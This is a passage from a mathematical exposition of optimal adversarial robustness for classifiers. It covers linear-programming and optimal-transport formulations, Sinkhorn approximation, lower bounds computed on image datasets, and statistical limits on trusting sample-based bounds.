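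minimise Σ_g w(g), so that for every data point z, the masses w(g) of the groups containing z add up to m(z)

and the optimal robust risk is 1 minus the minimum. In the triangle, with ε between 1 and 1.155, there are six feasible groups: three single points and three pairs. The solution gives 1/6 to each pair and nothing to the single points, so the minimum is 1/2.

The dual of this program belongs to the learner. It assigns to each data point a number q(z) ≥ 0, the probability of a correct answer that the learner can guarantee there, and the learner wants to

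maximise Σ_z m(z) q(z), so that within every feasible group the q(z) add up to at most 1

The triangle's solution is q = 1/2 at every corner, but a deterministic classifier can only guarantee 0 or 1 at each point. With two classes, the matching theorem used earlier shows that the dual always has an optimal solution whose values are all 0 or 1. It may not have one when there are more classes, and finding the best deterministic classifier is then a version of the maximum independent set problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

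The dual solution also yields an optimal classifier for every possible input. García Trillos and colleagues (2022) give a formula for it, which is simple when the attacker's budget is a radius ε. At an input x, the classifier gives class i the probability f_i(x), the largest q(z) among the class i data points within ε of x, or 0 if there are none. The points that supply these values are all within ε of x, so they form a feasible group and the probabilities add up to at most 1. The learner can give any remainder to any class. When García Trillos and colleagues computed approximate robust classifiers for three normally distributed classes in the plane, the regions became simpler as ε grew.

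The size of the program depends on the number of feasible groups. If K classes have n points each, there are (n + 1)^K − 1 possible groups, since each class contributes either one of its n points or none. The table shows the number for ten classes of 100 points each.

| Largest group allowed | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 451,000 |
| 3 | 120,451,000 |
| 10 | about 1.1 × 10^20 |

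(The 2024 paper gives a worst case that works out at 30,000 groups when the limit is two, but this leaves out the choice of which two classes to combine.)

At small radii, most possible groups aren't feasible, and the program can omit them without changing its answer. García Trillos and colleagues build the list of feasible groups in stages. They combine two groups of k − 1 points that share k − 2 members into a candidate group of k, and keep the candidate if some point lies within ε of all its members. This test takes most of the time. For Euclidean distance, the algorithm must check whether several high-dimensional balls intersect, which is a hard geometric problem. For a limit on the largest pixel change, it only needs to check that each pair of members has a point within ε of both.

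Dai and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at an equivalent problem using what they call a conflict hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of points, not just two. Here the points are the labelled examples, and each edge joins a set of examples that the attacker can make identical, so the edges are the feasible groups. On finite data with a fixed radius, the two approaches give the same linear program. The hypergraph version needs no transport theory, but its edges record only whether examples can be made identical. The transport version also accounts for the transport cost of doing so, and it applies to continuous data. According to García Trillos and colleagues, Dai and colleagues also explored leaving out large groups but did not develop a specialised algorithm.

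### Leaving out large groups

Suppose the program allows only groups of at most L points. All K classes remain in the problem, but at most L of them can appear in any one group. This restricts the attacker, so the minimum can only rise. One minus the minimum can therefore only fall, so it is still a lower bound on the optimal robust risk, and hence on the worst-case error of every classifier.

The restriction costs little if the best attack seldom uses large groups. García Trillos and colleagues prove that it lowers the computed risk by at most

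Σ_{k > L} (k/L − 1) × (covering mass of groups of size k in the best attack)

The factor k/L comes from replacing a group of k points with mass w by all its subgroups of size L. The attacker can do this because the members of each subgroup can still meet where the whole group met. Sharing the mass equally among the subgroups uses up the same amount of each point. Each unit of covering mass now covers L points instead of k, so the covering mass rises from w to wk/L.

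In the triangle with ε above 1.155, the best attack has a single group of three with covering mass 1/3. If groups are restricted to pairs (L = 2), the bound on the loss is (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6. The computed risk falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so the loss equals the bound. For the ten corners of the simplex at ε = 1.342, the same restriction lowers the computed risk from 0.9 to 0.5, and this loss of 0.4 also equals the bound.

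One can't evaluate the bound in advance, because it depends on the unrestricted solution. García Trillos and colleagues found the bound close to the actual loss on synthetic data with six classes, where they could compute that solution. For larger problems, one can raise L by one and see whether the risk changes. A small change is encouraging but doesn't prove that larger groups are unimportant.

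### The Sinkhorn alternative

The linear program can still be slow when many groups are feasible. The Sinkhorn algorithm, which dates from the 1960s and has become a standard tool in optimal transport, solves a smoothed version. It adds an entropy term with weight η, which encourages the attacker to spread mass over many groups. The solution then has the form

π_G = exp( (Σ_{i in G} g_i(x_i) − 1 − c_G) / η )

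with only one unknown number g_i(x_i) for each data point. Groups that can't meet have infinite cost and receive no mass.

The algorithm starts with all these numbers at zero. At each step, it compares the mass the groups take from each class with the mass that class has, picks the class with the largest mismatch, and adjusts that class's numbers until the masses agree. This disturbs the other classes, so the algorithm repeats the step until the total mismatch is small enough. A rounding step then scales down any groups that use too much mass and adds the missing mass as single points. The attacker could carry out the resulting attack, so its risk is a valid lower bound. García Trillos and colleagues say one can skip the rounding with almost no effect on the computed risk, though the guarantee is then only approximate.

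In the triangle with ε between 1 and 1.155, the true risk is 1/2 and the smoothed solution can be worked out by hand. With η = 0.3, too much mass stays in single points and the smoothed solution gives a risk of 0.397. The risk rises to 0.496 with η = 0.1 and to 0.49997 with η = 0.05, a common choice in practice.

Standard multimarginal solvers don't exploit this structure. In 2022, García Trillos and colleagues used one and restricted their image experiments to four classes, warning that the computing burden can become excessive beyond that. The 2024 algorithm needs a number of operations that grows roughly as

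L² K² × (number of feasible groups of size at most L) × log(Kn) / δ²

where δ is the permitted error and the data points have comparable weights. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as long. In general, multimarginal transport is NP-hard, so this efficiency depends on keeping the groups small or the radius small enough that few of them are feasible.

### Other costs and losses

The covering-measure problem also works when movement has a cost, which then affects which groups are worth merging. In the triangle, suppose that moving a unit of mass a distance d costs (d/ε)^p. For p = 2, merging a pair costs 2/ε² and merging all three costs 4/ε². The value of the game is ½(1 − 2/ε²) if the attacker uses only pairs and ⅔(1 − 2/ε²) if it merges all three. Both values become positive above ε = √2, where merging all three is always better, so pairs are never best. For p = 4, long moves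 cost relatively more, and pairs are best for ε between about 1.19 and 1.47. Above that range, merging all three is best. As p grows, the ends of the range approach 1 and 1.155, the corresponding values for the radius cost.

Kim and Kwon give a three-class example in which the radius cost makes the risk jump. They place three equally common classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and measure distance as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. With a radius of 1, all three points can reach the origin, and the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third point moves outwards by any amount, it can't meet either of the others, and the risk falls to 1/3. The jump is real, but they also claim wrongly that every optimal classifier for the original points gives each class probability 1/3 at the origin. A classifier that always answers the first class also has a risk of 2/3.

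For smooth costs, Kim and Kwon's uniqueness result for the best attack extends to more than two classes, but their proof that the best classifier is unique covers only two.

Handling other losses takes more than changing the cost. The covering measure works because, under the 0-1 loss, the learner does best by predicting a single class at each point. Under the log loss, the learner does best by predicting the class proportions at each point, so its loss depends on the masses of all the classes, not only the largest. Kim and Kwon report that researchers have recently extended the framework to nonlinear losses.

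The triangle can also be solved under the log loss. While only pairs can meet, the classifier that gives probability 1/2 to each class in the overlaps has a log loss of at most log 2, or about 0.69, wherever the attacker moves the points. Splitting every point between its two midpoints forces at least that loss on any classifier, so both strategies remain optimal. Once all three can meet, the lowest worst-case loss rises to log 3, or about 1.10. A deterministic classifier has an infinite loss from ε = 1 onwards, because the attacker can move some input to where the classifier assigns probability zero to its true class.

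## Lower bounds measured on image data, and how far a sample can be trusted

For a finite set of labelled images and an attacker limited to a given radius, the matching algorithm and the linear program give the lowest error any classifier could reach. Researchers have computed this minimum for several standard image collections, and it is well below the errors of trained networks. The values are exact for the images used, but it is much harder to draw conclusions from them about images in general.

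### Two classes at a time

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the optimal robust risk with that of trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They computed the optimum for classes 3 and 7 of each dataset, using 2,000 training images per class and a limit on how far an attacker could move each image in Euclidean distance. They then adversarially trained networks on the same two-class tasks and attacked them with at least 10 projected gradient steps per image.

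| Data | Classes | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Training fails beyond radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 3 and 7 | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | dresses and sneakers | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | cats and horses | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Training converged up to the radius in the last column, but the networks' error was above the optimum. This gap widened as the radius grew and was largest on CIFAR-10. Beyond the listed radius, training no longer converged, although the optimum was still below the networks' error. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at these larger radii the attacker can move a large share of the images close to the decision boundary.

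With a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, an attacker can turn 14 pixels from black to white, or change all 784 pixels by 0.14 each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and with a radius of 1.5 an attacker can change each one by about 7/255.

Raising the optimal risk to 1/2 took a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two collections. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the difference in radius comes from the size of the images. If two images differ by the same typical amount in each pixel value, their Euclidean distance is about twice as large with CIFAR-10's 3,072 values as with the other collections' 784.

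Pydi and Jog did the same calculation for classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and added SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. For every dataset except CIFAR-10, they drew 5,000 random images per class. On CIFAR-10 the optimal risk stayed at 0 for pixel limits as high as 40/255, five times the usual 8/255, and at a Euclidean radius of 3, six times the usual 1/2. So at the usual limits, no attacker can turn a cat and a dog from this sample into the same image.

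### Adding noise to raise the bound

Pydi and Jog think it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier for the true distributions at such large radii. To get a higher bound, they replaced each image with a normal distribution centred on it, with the same standard deviation σ in every pixel. They paired the images of the two classes and applied the exact result for two normal distributions within each pair. A pair at distance D then contributes an error of

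Q((D/2 − ε)/σ)

where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With σ equal to half the mean distance between images of the two classes, their lower bound for CIFAR-10 at radius 3 rises from 0 to 0.25.

They conclude that no algorithm can have an error below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 at this radius, even when trained on images with added noise. That doesn't follow, because the bound applies when the test images also have the noise, and a network trained on noisy images may do better on clean ones.

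The noise is also strong enough to make a photograph unrecognisable. A value of 0.25 at radius 3 fits a σ of about 9, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Most of that 0.25 comes from the noise, since the formula gives Q(1) = 0.16 for a pair at the mean distance before the attacker does anything.

### Ten classes

In a 2024 paper, García Trillos and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class. They computed the risk with groups of at most two images and then at most three, for limits on Euclidean distance and on the largest pixel change. The two results were nearly identical when the risk was below 0.3. At higher values they can differ more, because the learner can always classify one image in each group correctly, which caps the computed risk at 1/2 for pairs and 2/3 for groups of three. García Trillos and colleagues hope that practitioners will use such bounds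 to choose a training radius, since trying many radii by adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

The two-class results also extend to ten classes. A group of images can meet only if every two of them can, so if no two images from different classes can meet, the ten-class optimum is also 0. Pydi and Jog report very similar results for other pairs of classes, so the ten-class optimum on these CIFAR-10 images should be 0, or close to it, at a pixel limit of 8/255.

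Trained networks are far from that. Of the five networks that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025, the best before fine-tuning, by Cui and colleagues, still misclassified 29% of CIFAR-10 test images under a 20-step attack at 8/255. At a Euclidean radius of 1/2, the RobustBench networks in Bai and colleagues' 2023 work averaged 24% error under AutoAttack.

### What the gap can be blamed on

The comparison by Bhagoji and colleagues is easier to interpret because they attacked the networks on the same images they used to compute the optimum. A classifier with fewer errors on those images exists, so overlap between the classes can't explain the gap. The fact that the networks give a single answer for each image can't explain it either, because with two classes and an attacker limited to a radius, some optimal classifier does the same. Either the network can't represent a classifier with fewer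 errors, or training didn't produce it. The attack may also have missed some errors, which would make the true gap larger.

The 29% is harder to explain because it comes from test images, whereas the optimum of 0 applies to the images in the sample. A classifier reaches 0 if it outputs "cat" within 8/255 of every cat in the sample and "dog" within 8/255 of every dog. Its outputs elsewhere don't matter, so it could be a lookup table that misclassifies every new photograph. The optimum of 0 therefore doesn't show that a network could do well on new images, and some of the 29% may be unavoidable for any classifier.

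Bhagoji and colleagues write that their bound identifies the cases in which robust classification is possible. This is true for the images in the sample. For the population they came from, a positive bound can show that perfect robustness is impossible, but a bound of 0 doesn't show that it is possible.

### Why the sample optimum is too low on average

Let μ^n be a sample of n independent examples from the data distribution μ, and write R*(μ) for the optimal robust risk. Let f* be the best classifier for the population. Its worst-case loss on one random example has an expected value of R*(μ), and so does its average worst-case loss over the n examples. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on the sample as f* does. So R*(μ^n) is at most that average, and taking expected values gives

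E[R*(μ^n)] ≤ R*(μ)

The same argument works for an attacker who faces a penalty or has an average budget if we replace the worst-case loss with the corresponding term in the dual formula.

Similarly, comparing a sample with the same sample minus one example shows that the expected optimum never falls as n grows. The values for 100 images per class are therefore probably lower than those for the full collections. If a bound computed on all the available images is clearly higher than the same bound computed on half of them, more images would probably raise it further.

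The sample optimum can exceed the population optimum by chance, but rarely by much. Because the losses of f* lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that the sample optimum exceeds R*(μ) by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). This bound is about 4% for an excess of 0.02 with 4,000 images, or for an excess of 0.04 with 1,000 images.

If the optimum on 4,000 randomly drawn images is 0.10, the population optimum is very probably at least 0.08, regardless of the number of pixels. The sample gives no similar upper bound on the population optimum.

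### Distances in high dimension

The sample optimum can be far too low, as an artificial example shows. The example has 10,000 points drawn at random from a cube with 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Each point has label A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, regardless of its position. The best classifier therefore always predicts A and has an error of 0.4, with or without an attacker.

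The squared distance between two random points is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, each with mean 1/6, so it is close to 512, with a standard deviation of 11. Almost all pairs are therefore between 22 and 23 apart, and even the closest of the roughly 24 million pairs of an A and a B are about 21 apart. No pair can meet until the radius exceeds 10, so the sample optimum is 0 at any smaller radius, although the population optimum is 0.4 at these radii too.

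Collecting more points barely reduces the distance to the nearest neighbour. Halving that distance takes about 2^3072 times as many points (a 925-digit number), because a ball of half the radius has 2^(−3072) times the volume.

A sample of photographs can also miss overlap between classes, even though photographs are much more alike than random points in a cube and their labels depend on what they show. Two classes may overlap under attack in the population while the sample contains no two photographs, one from each class, close enough for the attacker to turn them into the same image.

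### When a tiny shift changes the optimal risk

With the radius cost, the sample optimum may fail to approach the population optimum even with unlimited data. In Kim and Kwon's three-class example, described above, all the mass can only just reach a common point, and moving one class outwards by any amount lowers the optimal risk from 2/3 to 1/3. They also show that if a sequence of distributions converges to μ, the limit of their optimal risks can be below R*(μ) but never above it.

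The optimal risk on a random sample can be lower than the population's at every sample size. Suppose class A lies evenly along the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) in the plane and class B along the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The classes are equally common, and the attacker has a Euclidean radius of 1/2. The attacker can move a class A point and a class B point to the same place only if they have exactly the same height. The whole population can be paired this way, so its optimal risk is 1/2. In a random sample no two heights agree exactly, so no points can be paired and the optimal risk is 0, however large the sample.

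A slightly larger radius removes the problem. With a radius of 0.51, points can meet if their heights differ by at most 0.2, and the sample optimum tends to 1/2 as n grows. Likewise, with a radius of 1.01 in Kim and Kwon's example, the third class can move outwards by 0.01 and the risk stays at 2/3.

The same is true of nearly every radius, for any data. With a large enough sample, some coupling matches almost all of the population's mass to sample points no more than δ away. An attacker with radius ε can use up to δ of it to move sample points to the matching population points, and then make any attack of radius ε − δ on the population. The sample optimum at ε is therefore at least the population optimum at ε − δ, up to a small error. The population optimum never falls as ε grows, so it has at most countably many jumps. At every other radius, the sample optimum converges to the population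 optimum.

The jumps alone are therefore a weak argument against the radius cost. A bigger practical problem is the size of δ, which is still above 20 for the 10,000 points in the cube.

### Central limit theorems for smooth costs

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon published a statistical theory for the version of the game in which the attacker pays a smooth cost, such as (d/ε)^p with p > 1. It relies on the function

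g_i(x) = inf over x′ of { f_i(x′) + c(x, x′) }

which is the probability of a correct answer after the attacker's best move from x, plus the cost of that move. The value of the game for the classifier f is 1 minus the average of g_i(x) over the data.

If the cost is (d/ε)², a move longer than ε has a cost above 1 and is never worthwhile. Within that distance the cost changes by at most 2/ε per unit of distance, and so does g_i. For the cost (d/ε)^p, this limit is p/ε. It grows without bound as p increases and the cost approaches the radius cost, which has no such limit.

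Write V(μ) for the value of the game at the optimum. Their first central limit theorem describes how much V(μ^n) varies from sample to sample:

√n (V(μ^n) − E[V(μ^n)]) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

where σ² is the variance of g_i(x) over a random example (x, i), for the optimal g. The theorem has two main conditions.

- The cost must meet the requirements of their uniqueness results, as (d/ε)^p does for p > 1.
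- Only one g may be optimal. For two classes, those results guarantee this as long as the best attack leaves some mass unpaired. For more classes Kim and Kwon have to assume it.

The second condition matters because class counts vary between samples. When all the mass is paired, the learner can shift loss from one class to the other without changing the population average, but the shift does change the average on a sample with more examples of one class. Each shift gives a different variance, so the formula no longer determines σ².

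Since g_i lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. With 4,000 images, the limiting distribution gives a standard deviation of at most 0.008. But the theorem describes variation around the expected sample value, which may be far from the population value.

The cube example meets both conditions and shows how large the difference can be. Under the cost (d/ε)², bringing together two points at distance D has cost D²/(2ε²) per unit of mass. For ε below about 15, no attack on the 10,000 points is worthwhile, so the sample value is 0, while the population value is 0.4. The theorem's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.005, but in practice every sample of this size gives a value of exactly 0. The theorem is correct in the limit, but the limit is only relevant for samples too large to collect.

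Their second theorem is centred on a population value, but it requires adding random noise to every input. If χ is the distribution of the noise and μ ∗ χ the distribution of the noisy data, then

√n (V(μ^n ∗ χ) − V(μ ∗ χ)) → a normal distribution with mean 0

The noise must be symmetric and have a smooth density with more than d/2 integrable derivatives, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that means more than 1,536 derivatives, which Gaussian noise has. The inputs must not have heavy tails, and images meet this condition because their pixel values are bounded. The boundary of each class's support must have zero volume, and the optimal g for the noisy data must be unique.

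Pydi and Jog's mixture of normal distributions is a noisy sample of exactly this kind, although their radius cost puts it outside the theorem.

V(μ ∗ χ) is the value for noisy images, which is close to the value for clean images only if the noise is small. By the slope limit, the noise changes the value by at most 2/ε times the noise's average length. With ε = 1/2 and 3,072 numbers per image, this bound is below 0.01 only if the noise has a standard deviation of less than 0.00005 per number. Noise that small fills almost none of the space between the sample images. The theorem also gives no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate.

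### The rate n^(−1/d)

Kim and Kwon also bound the cost of learning from a sample. Take the best classifier for the sample and let the attacker loose on it with the whole population. Let its excess be the amount by which its value then exceeds the optimum. They prove that

excess ≤ 2 max(2, L) W_1(μ, μ^n)

where L is the slope limit on g_i and W_1 includes a cost of 1 for changing a label. The proof uses the fact that the average of g_i(x) differs between the sample and the population by at most max(2, L) times W_1. The factor 2 arises because this step applies once to the sample's best classifier and once to the population's.

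To get a rate, they combine this with known results on how fast a sample approaches its population in W_1. For three or more dimensions,

expected excess ≤ 20 d max(2, L) M n^(−1/d)

where M is the cube root of the average of |x|³, so it measures the typical length of an input.

The CIFAR-10 training set has d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, so the last factor is 50,000^(−1/3072) ≈ 0.9965. Using 50,000 images therefore makes the bound only 0.35% smaller than using one. The rest of the expression is at least 122,880 times M. The excess can never be more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size.

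Images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For bounded data, Kim and Kwon give a second version whose main term falls as n^(−1/k), where k can be any number greater than both 2 and the data's intrinsic dimension. Roughly, this dimension measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover most of the data grows as the balls shrink.

| k | n^(−1/k) at n = 50,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
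|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.9965 | 2^3072 times |
| 30 | 0.70 | about a billion times |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 0.11 | 32 times |

A low intrinsic dimension therefore makes more data worth collecting, but the constants are still too large for the guarantee to be useful at present sample sizes. At k = 10, the main term is at least 2,200 × D² × n^(−1/10), where D is the diameter of the data. With D = 1 and n = 50,000 images, this is about 750.

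Even the first inequality, before these constants enter, is hard to satisfy. W_1(μ, μ^n) is at least the average distance from a new image to the nearest image in the sample, since the new image's mass has to travel at least that far. The bound on the excess multiplies W_1 by at least 4, so it can fall below 1 only if new images lie, on average, within 1/4 of a training image. One can check this on a test set.

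### Assuming more about the classifier or the data

All of these rates allow any classifier and assume little about the data, and stronger assumptions give better guarantees. The bounds of Birrell and Shen, given earlier for training, cover only a chosen set of models whose loss changes by at most a fixed M per unit of distance. If the loss has this property, so does the worst loss within a radius, and shifting the data by a distance t changes the risk by at most Mt. A jump like the one from 2/3 to 1/3 therefore can't happen, even with the radius cost. Birrell and Shen also show that, with high probability, the best model for the sample is nearly the best in the set for the population. But the optimum within the set is not a lower bound for classifiers outside it.

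Assumptions about the data can help even more. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) calculate exactly how much a sample helps when the classes are normal distributions with means m and −m and the learner has to estimate m. They assume that the entries of m are independent normal variables with mean 0. The learner does best by combining this assumption with n labelled examples to estimate m, then using the estimate in the robust linear classifier.

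This example has 3,072 independent features with variance 1, and the entries of m have a standard deviation of 0.134. The table gives the approximate expected error of the best learning rule, both without an attacker and against one who can change each feature by up to 0.1.

| Training examples | No attack | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 |
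| unlimited | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Ten examples are plenty when there is no attacker, but they are nearly useless against one because the learner's estimates of the entries of m are still small, usually below 0.1. The attacker can therefore cancel most of them.

Schmidt and colleagues had found earlier that the number of examples needed against an attacker grows in proportion to ε²d, up to a factor of log d. Bhagoji and colleagues' exact formula removes the uncertainty about the log d factor.

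A hundred examples are enough here despite the 3,072 dimensions, because the learner knows the form of the distribution and only has to estimate one vector. Nobody has a comparably simple description of photographs of cats and dogs.
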